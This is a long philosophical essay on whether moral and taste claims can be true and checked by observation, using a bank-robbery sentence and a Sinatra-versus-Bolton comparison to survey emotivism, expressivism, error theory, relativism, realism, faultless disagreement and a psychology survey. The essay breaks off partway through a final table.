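Almost nobody disputes that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong, so we can use this example to ask whether a moral claim can be true without arguing about the claim itself. Most of the people psychologists have asked condemn the robber, and so do philosophers. But philosophers disagree about whether the claim is true, false or neither, and about whether anyone could check it by observation.

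### The verification principle

The best-known argument that moral claims are neither true nor false comes from A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Ayer wrote the book after a stay in Vienna with the logical positivists, a circle of philosophers and scientists who used the verification principle to reject questions that experience can't help to answer. In Ayer's version of the principle, a sentence has literal meaning only if its truth or falsity follows from the meanings of its words, as with "All bachelors are unmarried", or if some possible observation would be relevant to whether it is true.

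The principle allows claims that nobody can check in practice. In 1936 nobody could see the far side of the moon, but Ayer accepted that the claim that there are mountains there was meaningful, because he knew what observations would decide it. In 1946 he added that past events are also observable in principle, since it is only an accident that we live now and not then. The claim that Caesar had an even number of hairs is therefore meaningful, though it fails the schoolroom definition of a fact. Ayer also did not require proof. No number of observations can establish with certainty that arsenic is always poisonous, so a principle that required certainty would have made the general laws of science meaningless.

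Applied to the bank robbery, the argument runs:

1. A sentence that isn't true or false by definition has literal meaning only if some possible observation is relevant to its truth.
2. "Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong" isn't true or false by definition. Someone who denies it may be wicked but hasn't misunderstood a word.
3. No possible observation is relevant to its truth.
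4. So it has no literal meaning, and is neither true nor false.

A security camera could record an armed robbery, but not its wrongness. Ayer considered two ways to define "wrong" in terms of something observable, as "generally disapproved of" and as "produces less happiness than some alternative". He rejected both because someone can say "Most people approve of this, but it's wrong" or "This would make people happiest, but it's wrong" without contradicting themselves.

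In 1903, G. E. Moore had used a similar test, now called the open question argument. No matter how we describe an action in non-moral terms, it still seems an open question whether the action is good. Moore concluded that goodness is a property that no science can detect. Other philosophers said that we know about right and wrong by intuition, but Ayer objected that people's intuitions conflict and nobody has a test for deciding between them.

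Ayer's own theory, emotivism, is that moral words express feelings. If I say "You acted wrongly in stealing that money", I state only that you stole it, and "wrongly" adds only what a horrified tone of voice would add. The bank-robbery sentence likewise amounts to "Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday!", with exclamation marks that show disapproval. Expressing disapproval is different from reporting it, just as a yawn expresses boredom but "I'm bored" reports it and can be a lie. If moral sentences reported feelings, they would be true whenever the speaker was sincere. On Ayer's theory they are never true, though they can stir up feelings in others or work as commands.

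Ayer accepted that two people who disagree about whether thrift is a virtue don't contradict each other. He thought that moral arguments are really about facts, such as somebody's motives or the effects of their actions, and that people who agree on the facts and still differ can only resort to abuse. By 1946 he had softened this a little, allowing that people can disagree about values without contradicting each other, as they do about matters of taste, and that well-chosen emotive language can bring them to agree.

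### Does the principle pass its own test?

The verification principle doesn't seem true by definition, since many people who understand the word "meaning" reject it. It is also hard to think of an observation that would count for or against it. So it seems to have no literal meaning by its own standard.

In his 1946 introduction, Ayer replied that the principle is a definition, not an empirical hypothesis. He was proposing to use "meaning" in the sense in which people understand scientific and everyday statements. This answers the objection, but it weakens the argument about the bank robbery. Ayer admitted that people can reject a proposed definition, and he doubted that any metaphysician would now accept his. Someone who thinks the bank-robbery sentence is true can say that moral sentences have meaning in some other sense.

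Ayer also had trouble stating the principle precisely. His first exact version counted a sentence as verifiable if, together with other premises, it entails an observation that those premises don't entail alone. The sentence "Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong" passes this test when combined with the premise "If robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong, this page is white", because together they entail that the page is white, which one can see. The same method works for any sentence, including Ayer's own example, "the Absolute is lazy".

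He therefore restricted the extra premises to ones that are themselves verifiable or true by definition. But the logician Alonzo Church found a way round the restriction in 1949, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains. Church's method, filled in with everyday observations, uses a premise like this:

Either it isn't raining and the bus is late, or the cat is asleep and robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday isn't wrong.

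Take the premise "Either it is not raining and the bus is late, or the cat is asleep and robbing the bank is not wrong." If we see that it is raining, the first half is false, so the second half must be true and the cat must be asleep. We can observe that, so the premise counts as verifiable and Ayer's rule lets us use it. If we instead combine the premise with the claim that robbing the bank is wrong, the second half is false, so the first half must be true and the bus must be late. The moral claim has helped to entail an observation, so it counts as verifiable too. We can't really check whether robbing a bank is wrong by seeing whether a bus is late, but Ayer couldn't use his principle to exclude moral sentences without a version that rules out such tricks.

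Emotivism can be defended without the verification principle. Ayer thought it "valid on its own account", and not all the positivists were emotivists. Another argument for it starts from motivation. People who think an action is wrong are usually at least a little reluctant to do it, while a belief about a bank's opening hours motivates only people who want something from the bank. If beliefs alone never motivate us, a moral judgement must be something other than a belief, or at least something more. Opponents argue that beliefs alone can motivate us, or point out that someone can be too depressed or too callous to care about what they know is wrong.

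### If robbery is wrong

A more serious difficulty for emotivism comes from a very simple argument:

1. If robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong, then paying someone to rob it for you is wrong.
2. Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong.
3. Therefore paying someone to rob it for you is wrong.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3. Emotivism explains line 2 as expressing disapproval of robbing the bank. But line 1 doesn't express that disapproval. A bank robber with no regrets could accept line 1, thinking only that if one act is wrong, so is the other. So if "wrong" gets its meaning from expressing disapproval, it means one thing in line 2 and something else after "if" in line 1.

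An argument isn't valid if a word changes meaning partway through, as "bank" does in "If Ann is at the bank, she is beside the river. Ann is at the bank, paying in a cheque. Therefore she is beside the river." The moral argument doesn't seem to have this flaw, and the emotivist needs to explain why not.

Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, made the point with an argument about tormenting a cat and getting one's little brother to torment it. He said that the word "bad" must mean exactly the same thing each time it occurs. He credited the underlying idea to the logician Gottlob Frege, who had seen that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. John Searle raised the objection independently, according to Schroeder (2008) in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, explains that on Ayer's account, "wrong" works more like "dammit" than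 like "common". "If robbing banks is common" makes sense, but "if dammit, robbing banks" doesn't.

Comparing moral sentences with commands doesn't help much. R. M. Hare pointed out that commands can be used in reasoning, as when "If it's raining, take an umbrella" and "It's raining" lead to "Take an umbrella." But the command in that example is in the main clause. A command can't go in the "if" clause, which is where "wrong" appears in line 1.

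### The replies of Blackburn and Gibbard

Philosophers now use "expressivism" for theories that keep Ayer's idea that moral sentences express attitudes but also try to account for moral reasoning. Simon Blackburn suggested in 1984 that line 1 expresses an attitude towards attitudes. Someone who accepts it approves of people disapproving of paying for the robbery if they disapprove of the robbery itself. A person who accepts lines 1 and 2 but doesn't disapprove of paying therefore fails to meet their own standards and has what Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility".

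Critics replied that this kind of failure is different from a contradiction. If I disapprove of people who condemn lying and then lie, and I do the same, I'm a hypocrite, but I haven't contradicted myself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* gives a related example: "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is." This is odd to say, but both halves could be correct, so it isn't a contradiction. Blackburn needed to explain why accepting lines 1 and 2 while rejecting line 3 is contradictory and not just odd.

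Allan Gibbard came closer to a logic in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), which treats a moral judgement as ruling out combinations of facts and norms. For example, the judgement that Ann did something wrong on Tuesday rules out the combination in which she robbed a bank and the norms allow robbing banks, and the one in which she stayed at home and the norms allow staying at home. It doesn't rule out the combination in which she robbed a bank and the norms forbid it. The judgement therefore depends both on what Ann did and on which norms one accepts, as the answer to a mixed question does.

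For the argument about paying a robber, the facts don't matter, and there are only four kinds of norms to consider:

| What the norms forbid | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both robbing and paying | allows | allows |
| Robbing only | rules out | allows |
| Paying only | allows | rules out |
| Neither | allows | rules out |

Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has ruled out all norms except those that forbid both acts, and so has already accepted line 3. Gibbard's later version replaces norms with plans about what to do in every possible situation, including other people's. In both versions, "wrong" contributes the same meaning to a sentence whether or not it follows "if", and nobody has to mention a moral fact.

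But a realist, who thinks there are moral facts, could use the same table. "Ruling out" a set of norms might just be believing that those norms are incorrect. To keep the theory expressivist, Gibbard has to say what sort of attitude rules out a norm, and why it conflicts with accepting one. The word "not" makes this harder than it looks. There are three places to put it in "Fred believes that robbing banks is wrong":

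- Fred doesn't believe that robbing banks is wrong.
- Fred believes that not robbing banks is wrong.
- Fred believes that robbing banks is not wrong.

On a simple expressivist view, believing that something is wrong is disapproving of it. This view can explain only the first two of these sentences: "Fred doesn't believe that robbing banks is wrong," "Fred believes that not robbing banks is wrong," and "Fred believes that robbing banks is not wrong." The first means that Fred doesn't disapprove of robbing banks, and the second means that he disapproves of not robbing them. "Fred disapproves of robbing banks" has no other place for a "not" that would give the meaning of the third. The third also differs in meaning from the first, because if Fred has never thought about bank robbery, the first is true and the third is false. An expressivist can add a new attitude, such as tolerating, but then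 has to explain why tolerating something is inconsistent with disapproving of it.

Mark Schroeder tried to repair this in a 2008 book, *Being For*. If thinking robbery wrong is being in favour of blaming people for it, there is room for another "not", because Fred can be in favour of *not* blaming them. The two attitudes clash in the same way as intending to go to Paris and intending not to. But to handle sentences that mix moral and ordinary claims, Schroeder had to treat ordinary beliefs as ways of being in favour of something too, and he ended the book doubtful that expressivism would work. In a later essay he describes the problem as "not as clearly fatal as I once thought" and offers a solution close to Blackburn's original one. Others, such as Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), defend hybrid theories, on which a moral sentence expresses both a belief and an attitude. The problem seems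 to have defeated Ayer's simple version of expressivism, but not every version.

Blackburn also wanted to reclaim the word "true" for expressivists. On a minimal view of truth, calling a sentence true just repeats it. If so, anyone willing to say that robbing the bank is wrong can also say that it's *true* that robbing it is wrong, and expressivists can talk about moral truth like everyone else. Ayer held this view of truth but avoided the conclusion by denying that moral sentences are assertions.

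Calling moral sentences true doesn't solve Geach's problem, though. James Dreier imagines a community that shouts "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention and later starts saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence has the right grammar, and one could say it is true if and only if Bob is hiyo, but we still wouldn't understand "If Bob is hiyo, there is a dingo about."

### The view that all such claims are false

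The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie agreed with Ayer that there are no moral facts, but thought that people who make moral claims are trying to state such facts. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that "wrong" in its ordinary sense implies an authority that doesn't depend on anybody's wishes. In that sense, if the robbery is wrong, the robber ought not to commit it even if he would enjoy the holiday, fears nobody and cares about nobody. Mackie thought that nothing has such authority, so on his view the bank-robbery sentence is false, roughly as "Ann is a witch" is false because there are no witches. Philosophers call this view error theory.

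Mackie's error theory can account for the argument about paying a robber because "wrong" means the same thing throughout. On this view, the argument is valid but line 2 is false. Late in life, Ayer came to think that Mackie might have been closer to the truth.

Mackie gave two main arguments against moral facts. Moral codes differ between societies, and he thought these differences look more like the results of different ways of life than like better and worse views of the same facts. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. He also argued that moral facts would be very strange, because they would have to give everyone a reason to act regardless of their desires, and we would need a special faculty to discover such facts.

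The argument from disagreement isn't very strong. People also disagreed for centuries about what causes disease, and much moral disagreement rests on differing beliefs about the facts, as the dispute about capital punishment partly does. The argument from strangeness is better, but it may also count against reasons for belief, which, like moral reasons, have authority over people who don't care about them. If the evidence shows that the earth is round, a flat-earther ought to believe it whether they want to or not. Anyone who rejects moral reasons because of their authority therefore seems to have to explain reasons for belief. Some error theorists accept that there are no reasons for belief either, which makes it awkward for them to say that we have reason to believe error theory.

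Mackie's view that the bank-robbery sentence is false doesn't imply that robbing the bank is all right, though people sometimes worry that it does. He thought "Robbing the bank is morally permissible" was false too, because it also claims a moral authority that he thought didn't exist. The rest of his book is about which moral rules people would do well to adopt.

### Relativism

A relativist thinks the bank-robbery sentence can be true, but only relative to a moral code. Gilbert Harman compared this to motion. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask whether the passenger is *really* moving. In the same way, an act may be wrong relative to one code but not another, and there is no further question of which code is true.

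Pölzler and Wright (2019) distinguish two forms of relativism in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*. Cultural relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on what most people in a culture think, while individual subjectivists hold that it depends on what a particular person thinks. Either form makes moral claims easy to check, by doing a survey or asking the person. Relativism also fits Mackie's observation that moral codes vary, without making every moral claim false.

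But the survey seems to answer a different question. Suppose an abolitionist in a slave-owning society says that slavery is wrong, and a pollster shows that 90% of the population think it's fine. If "wrong" means "wrong by my society's code", the poll refutes the abolitionist, and no one who attacks their own society's code can be right. If it means "wrong by my own code", the abolitionist is right, but so is the slave owner who replies that slavery isn't wrong, and the two don't contradict each other even though they think they do.

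A relativist can answer that the two people still have what Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude. That explains why they keep arguing, but not why each thinks the other is mistaken. Some relativists instead say that a sentence's truth depends on the standards of the person assessing it, a view better known from arguments about taste.

Relativism does not imply tolerance, though people are often drawn to it because it seems tolerant. "No society should interfere with another's customs" is itself a moral claim, so under relativism it is true only relative to codes that include it. A relativist whose own code favours conquest therefore has no reason to leave other societies alone.

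### Realism and moral knowledge

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If robbing the bank is wrong, it would still be wrong if the robber, the police and everyone else came to approve of it. Most of us talk this way, and realism makes the argument about paying a robber as straightforward as one about buses. But realists struggle to explain how we could know which moral claims are true.

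Realists who follow Moore, called non-naturalists, hold that wrongness isn't the sort of property that the sciences study. Many of them compare morality to mathematics, where people can work out the right answer to a question, such as whether there is a largest prime number, by reasoning rather than observation. But mathematicians can prove their answers, and these realists still have to meet Ayer's objection that nobody has a test for deciding between conflicting moral intuitions.

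John Rawls described one possible test, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It begins with judgements we make calmly and confidently, such as that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong. We look for a principle that would explain them, perhaps that it's always wrong to take or use other people's property without permission. Then we try it on other cases. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin to survive, and most people think that's fine. So we add an exception for when a life is at stake. But that exception would let me take the last dose of a drug from another patient when either of us would die without it, which seems wrong, so we have to amend the principle again.

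Sometimes we give up the judgement instead of the principle. Many people once felt sure that sex between men was wrong, but gave up that judgement when they couldn't find a principle that supported it and that they could accept in other cases. In the wider form of the method that Norman Daniels described in 1979, we also use what we know from psychology, economics and other fields. The process stops, at least for a while, when our judgements, principles and this wider knowledge fit together.

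This is a kind of checking, because a principle can fail. But the test is how well the principle fits our other judgements, and if those are bad, the result may be too. A consistent racist could reach an equilibrium. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone could start from the considered judgement that we are sometimes required to kill people at random, follow the method perfectly and end up with a dreadful morality. Defenders reply that scientists also have to start by trusting something, namely their senses. That's true, but a scientist who doubts one instrument can use another that works differently, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be in ethics. Two people who follow the method faithfully may reach different conclusions, and the method then gives them no standard that both accept. Rawls didn't claim that it would lead everyone to one set of moral truths.

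### Whether observation could show that robbery is wrong

Naturalist realists disagree with nearly everyone above. They think that wrongness is an ordinary property of actions, related to how those actions affect human needs and cooperation, and that we learn about it from experience.

Richard Boyd and others answer Moore's open question argument with an analogy from chemistry. A competent English speaker in 1700 could have wondered whether water was H₂O, and no dictionary would have settled the question, but water was still H₂O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, they argue that "wrong" and some description of harm could similarly pick out the same property without having the same meaning. If so, Ayer was wrong to think he could refute such theories by showing that one can deny them without contradiction.

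Harman had raised a different problem in 1977. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of that thought includes a proton. Suppose you see some children set fire to a cat and immediately think that it is wrong. Harman said that to explain why you think so, we need the children, the cat and your upbringing, but we don't need to suppose that the act really is wrong.

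Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we appeal to moral facts in explanations all the time. Historians explain some of what Hitler did by saying he was morally depraved. If he hadn't been, he wouldn't have done those things, and we wouldn't have believed he was depraved. So the depravity seems to help explain our belief, just as the proton helps explain the physicist's.

Harman's side can say that the hatred and indifference explain everything, and that "depraved" adds only our verdict on them. Sturgeon would answer that the depravity consists partly in the hatred and indifference, as heat consists in the movement of molecules. Whether observation can support the bank-robbery sentence depends on which side is right. Everyone agrees that we can observe what robberies do to cashiers. If wrongness consists in effects like these, observing them gives us evidence of wrongness. If it doesn't, we still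 need the premise that such effects make an act wrong.

A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons gives some reason to doubt that "wrong" gets its meaning in the way "water" does. They imagine a planet like ours whose inhabitants use "wrong" to guide and criticise action, as we do. In their example, our use of the word tracks an act's consequences, while theirs tracks whether the act breaks certain duties. If they called some other liquid "water", we would say they were talking about something else. But if they called an act wrong that we call right, we would be more inclined to say they disagreed with us. Some naturalists reply that our reactions to such an odd story aren't good evidence about meaning.

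### Cruelty, violence and inflation

All these arguments assume that we can tell evaluations from descriptions. Hilary Putnam attacked that assumption in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), using the thick concept "cruel". If I say that a child's teacher is very cruel, I don't need to add that I'm criticising him. But a historian can write that a king was exceptionally cruel, or that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions, and there the word seems to describe and explain. Putnam thought it pointless to ask whether the word is really evaluative or descriptive.

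The usual reply is that "cruel" has two parts, a description such as "causes great suffering" and a negative verdict. Putnam answered that surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without being cruel, and that someone can cruelly ruin a young person's prospects without the victim ever feeling pain. One could try "causes suffering or loss that isn't for the victim's good", but "good" is an evaluation. John McDowell had argued in 1981 that someone who didn't understand why people care about cruelty couldn't work out which new cases to call cruel.

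John Dupré argues in *Fact and Value* that many words in science both describe and evaluate. His example is "Sam is a violent little boy". A psychologist could define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, and then insist that the statement is purely factual, but Sam's parents wouldn't hear it that way. Dupré admits that the definition makes the word more precise, but says that people want the precise measure only because they care about violence. He discusses rape as a clearer case. The law once held that a man couldn't rape his wife, because it gave wives no right to refuse. What counts as rape depends on what rights people have over their own bodies, so anyone studying its causes needs some view about values to know what they are studying.

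He makes a similar claim about inflation. Suppose food prices rise by 10%, flight prices fall by 10%, and the nation spends equal amounts on each. Average prices haven't changed. But for a poor household that spends 80% of its money on food and 20% on flights, prices have risen by 6%. Which figure the government should use to adjust pensions depends on what it wants pensions to do.

The inflation example shows less than Dupré suggests. Choosing an index involves values, but once we have chosen one, people with different values can calculate it and get the same number, just as they can count civil servants once they agree to count full-time equivalents. A measurement can be purely factual even though we make it because the subject matters to us. This reply is harder to apply to the example of rape, because people who disagree about rights will disagree about which acts to count.

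Defenders of the two-part view can also offer a better analysis than "causes great suffering". Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggested in 2009 that a thick word can mean something like "bad because of some feature of a certain general kind", where the speaker's values help determine which feature. That would explain why an outsider finds the word hard to apply, while keeping the evaluation separate from the description. Pekka Väyrynen points to words like "lewd". People who see nothing wrong with open displays of sexuality can still learn what others will call lewd without condemning it. So McDowell's claim seems too strong, at least for some thick words.

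Putnam and Dupré both accept that there is some difference between facts and values. Dupré grants that "electrons have negative charge" is value-free, and Putnam objected only to making the difference so sharp that factual claims can be true while value judgements merely express feelings. He also pointed out that scientists choose between theories partly for their simplicity and coherence, which are values too. If all value judgements were just expressions of feeling, it would be hard to see how science could be rational. One can reply that simplicity and coherence concern what to believe rather than how to behave, but Ayer's division made no exception for them.

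If Putnam is right about "cruel", someone who watched the robber torment the cashier could observe that he was cruel, and so check at least one evaluative claim. The bank-robbery sentence differs because "wrong" has hardly any descriptive content. A person can agree that an act was cruel, such as a harsh interrogation that saved lives, and still ask whether it was wrong all things considered.

### How the theories compare

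David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. About 21% took the non-cognitivist side, on which moral judgements aren't beliefs, including some who would call moral sentences true in the minimal sense. So only a minority hold that the bank-robbery sentence has no truth value. That doesn't show they are mistaken, but it does mean nobody can take their view for granted.

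More of the theories agree that observation alone can't check the sentence. Ayer, Blackburn, Mackie and the non-naturalists all accept this, although they disagree about almost everything else. Naturalist realists reject it, and nearly a third of those who answered a more detailed question in the same survey favoured naturalist realism. Relativists also reject it in a sense, since they think people can observe what a moral code forbids, but the robber can't learn which code to follow by surveying them.

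| Theory | Is the bank-robbery sentence truth-apt? | Is it checkable by observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotivism (Ayer) | No | No |
| Expressivism (Blackburn, Gibbard) | Only in the minimal sense, in which calling it true repeats it | No |
| Error theory (Mackie) | Yes, and it is false | No; the case against it is a philosophical argument |
| Relativism (Harman) | Yes, relative to a moral code | Yes, once we say whose code |
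| Non-naturalist realism (Moore) | Yes | Not by observation alone; we also need reflection |
| Naturalist realism (Boyd, Sturgeon) | Yes | Yes, as part of a wider theory of human needs |

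## Whether Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton

In an experiment at Princeton University, the psychologists Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked students about the sentence "Frank Sinatra was a better singer than is Michael Bolton". They also asked about many others, including the one about robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. Sinatra made his name with the big bands around 1940, and Bolton sold millions of soul ballads around 1990. Students mostly agreed that Sinatra was better, with an average rating of 4.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, but 97% called the sentence an opinion and 3% called it true.

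Parts of the comparison are factual. One could measure each singer's range, or time how long a phrase he could sing on one breath, which Sinatra was famous for. Suppose Ann and Ben have heard all the records and agree on everything of this kind. Ann still thinks that Sinatra was better, and Ben thinks that he wasn't. Many people would say that they disagree and that neither is mistaken, but it is hard to say this without contradiction:

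1. Ann and Ben disagree, because Ben believes the denial of what Ann believes.
2. Neither of them is mistaken.
3. Anyone who believes something untrue is mistaken.
4. A claim and its denial can't both be true.

If Ben believes the denial of what Ann believes, and a claim and its denial can't both be true, then Ann or Ben believes something untrue. By claim 3, that person is mistaken, which contradicts claim 2. All four claims seem true, but at least one must be false.

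In *Faultless disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel introduced the term for cases like this one. In a faultless disagreement, one person believes something, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake or would improve by giving up their belief. Kölbel says such disagreements could also be about moral value or probability, but he takes most of his examples from taste, where he thinks the intuition that neither person is at fault is strongest.

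### Whose taste the sentence is about

The simplest solution is to deny that Ann and Ben disagree. If Ann says "I'm hungry" and Ben says "I'm not hungry", both can be right, because each is talking only about themselves. Contextualists think sentences about taste work in much the same way. Ann means that Sinatra was better by her standards, and Ben means that he wasn't better by Ben's. Zakkou defends contextualism about personal taste in the book *Faultless Disagreement*.

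Some arguments about singers do end this way. If Ann was thinking of phrasing and Ben of high notes, their dispute was what Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, call "merely verbal", and they can stop once they explain what they meant. But if contextualism is right, some ordinary conversations should sound odd. In an example from Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, Eve says, "No, Beethoven is a better composer than Mozart." On a contextualist reading, her "No" is like answering "I'm hungry" with "No, I'm not." A contextualist can reply that people who argue about music usually assume they share a standard, or hope to. That seems right for two friends choosing a record, but less so for Ben, who can think a long-dead critic's review is wrong even though he knows he doesn't share the critic's taste.

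Kölbel's own answer is to keep the disagreement and revise claim 4. Ann and Ben are talking about the same claim, but it is true from her perspective and untrue from his. Claim 4 looked right because a claim and its denial can't both be true from the same perspective. People are mistaken only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective, and neither Ann nor Ben does. Ben could still make a mistake about taste, for instance by confusing two recordings.

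In John MacFarlane's version of relativism, set out in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), the truth of a claim about taste depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it, rather than the speaker's taste at the time. Suppose Ann said at fifteen that Bolton was the better singer, but now prefers Sinatra. If her taste at fifteen decides the matter, her remark was true and she has nothing to take back. But adults who have stopped liking a singer often say "I was wrong about him." MacFarlane's view explains this, because Ann should now judge her earlier remark by her current taste, call it false and withdraw it.

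Relativists want to explain how Ann and Ben disagree, but they may still fail to. "It's raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, and someone who believes it on Monday doesn't disagree with someone who denies it on Tuesday. If Ann's belief need only be true for Ann and Ben's for Ben, their case looks similar. MacFarlane replies that anyone can accept both views about the rain as accurate, but no one can accept both beliefs about Sinatra from a single perspective. This difference is real, but it means that Ann has to regard Ben's belief as inaccurate, which is most of what people mean by calling it a mistake.

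Ann and Ben might also disagree in attitude, in Stevenson's sense. If calling Sinatra better expresses a liking rather than a belief, neither has a false belief, yet they still clash. This account is most convincing when they are sharing a car with one stereo. With headphones, neither needs the other to change, but they may still think they disagree. The account also has trouble explaining sentences with "if", a problem Geach found in Ayer's account of moral words.

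### Hume's critics

David Hume thought that in some disputes about taste one side is wrong. His essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) starts from the popular view that all tastes are equally good, because a feeling doesn't refer to anything outside itself. Hume noticed that people abandon this view when the difference in quality is large enough. Someone who called the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal would seem as absurd as someone who said a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

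Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to show that taste can be more or less accurate. Two men try the wine from a cask. One notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the cask is emptied, it turns out to contain an old key on a leather strap. Hume thought that a good critic needs this delicacy of taste, along with good sense, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. In his view, the joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. If they all prefer Sinatra, then Ben is mistaken and claim 2 is false.

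Finding the key showed that the men had detected something in the wine, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. Jerrold Levinson asked in 2002 why someone who is happy with lesser art should care what ideal critics enjoy. He answered, roughly, that these critics are good at picking out works that have pleased people across centuries and cultures, so the works they choose are likely to reward the rest of us more than lesser art does. Ben can test this on himself. If he listens as the critics advise for a year and still gets more out of Bolton than Sinatra, it is hard to see what mistake he is making.

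Hume didn't expect good critics to agree about everything. He wrote that a man may love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and that some differences of temperament, age and country are "blameless on both sides". Philosophers often cite him for the view that one side is wrong, but he also accepted something close to faultless disagreement. Ann and Ben's dispute could be like one over Milton and Ogilby, where Hume thought one side was wrong, or like one over Ovid and Tacitus, where he thought neither was. The Princeton students didn't make this distinction. Of those who rated the statements, 84% called it an opinion that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown, the author of *The Da Vinci Code*, and 90% said the same of *Schindler's List* being a better film than *Police Academy*.

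Other philosophers think there is a single right answer but don't blame the person who misses it. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the view that one side may hold a false belief even though both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. Davis, in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, discusses a similar view that Crispin Wright once held, on which two people with the same standards and all the relevant information can disagree without fault, though only one is right. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the faultlessness we see in disputes about taste is compatible with realism.

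These philosophers can reject claim 3, since a careful doctor who gives the wrong diagnosis has done nothing blameworthy. But the doctor would be better off giving up the false belief, so the case fails Kölbel's test, which requires that neither side would improve by giving up its belief. Such a case also doesn't seem to be what people have in mind when they call something a matter of taste.

*The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used the appearance of faultless disagreement to argue both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. How people should respond to someone who disagrees with them may be a better guide to which view is right.

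### How much an opponent's view should count

Ann and Ben split a restaurant bill in their heads. Ann gets £43 each and Ben gets £45. They have seen the same bill, and each knows that the other is equally good at arithmetic. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and David Christensen used a case like this in 2007 to argue that both should become much less confident in their answers.

Suppose each of them gets such sums right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that Ann is right and Ben wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. Ann can therefore be 95% sure of her answer before she hears Ben's, but if his is different, the probability that she is right falls to about 4.75/9.75, or 49%.

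*Disagreement* (2012) presents the sceptical argument that Richard Feldman and others have built on such cases. On this argument, if you disagree with someone you acknowledge as a peer, it is irrational to keep your belief, and you should suspend judgement. That would leave most of us with few opinions on politics or history. The article's subtitle, "A Good Peer Is Hard to Find", suggests the reply that peers are rare, since two historians of 1914 have rarely read the same documents with equal skill. Thomas Kelly has replied that the original evidence still counts, so someone who reasoned correctly from it has better grounds for keeping their belief. And if Ben had said £450 each, Ann could reasonably conclude that he had made a mistake, because that is more than the whole bill.

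The arithmetic treats Ann and Ben like two thermometers in the same room. If their readings differ, at least one is wrong, and there is no more reason to trust one than the other. But if Ben's enjoyment of Bolton shows only what Ben enjoys, it is more like a reading from a thermometer in another room. Hardly anyone would tell Ann to become 49% confident that Sinatra was the better singer because she has met a well-informed Bolton fan.

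According to *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision*, a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to revise its belief. The paper presents this as a problem for relativists. They claim to preserve the disagreement that contextualists lose, but the disagreement they preserve lacks its usual significance. A relativist could answer that disagreements about taste do lack that significance.

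Still, people don't ignore each other's tastes. If Ben has recommended records that Ann came to love, she has a good reason to play Bolton again. Hume would say that Ben may have noticed something she missed. A relativist can say that Ben's taste predicts hers, just as a streaming service recommends songs to people with similar listening histories. But if Ann listens again carefully and still prefers Sinatra, she can stop there even though Ben still prefers Bolton, whereas if they both recalculate the restaurant bill and still get different answers, they should be as worried as before.

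### What the Princeton students said

Goodwin and Darley asked whether people treat morality more like a matter of fact or a matter of taste. They gave 50 undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students rated how much they agreed with each statement, then said whether it was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude".

The experimenters then picked five statements that the student felt strongly about: two on ethics and one of each other kind. They told the student that somebody else they had tested sharply disagreed, and offered four answers:

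- The other person is surely mistaken.
- Possibly neither of you is mistaken.
- You may be mistaken, and the other person correct.
- Other.

A response scored 3 for objectivity if the student called the statement true or false and thought somebody was mistaken. It scored 1 if the student called the statement an opinion and thought nobody had to be mistaken, and 2 if the student gave one answer of each kind.

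| Kind of statement | Example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 2.91 |
| Ethics | Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is morally bad | 2.56 |
| Convention | Wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong | 2.00 |
| Taste | Sinatra was a better singer than Bolton | 1.34 |

Weak feelings don't fully explain the low score for taste. The students rated their agreement that Bill Clinton was a better public speaker than George W. Bush at 5.52 out of 6, yet 88% called the claim an opinion. But the gap between ethics and convention was no longer statistically significant when Goodwin and Darley controlled for how strongly the students agreed with each statement.

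The average for ethics also conceals a very wide spread in what the students called true:

| Ethical statement | Called it true |
|---|---|
| Firing on a crowded street is bad | 68% |
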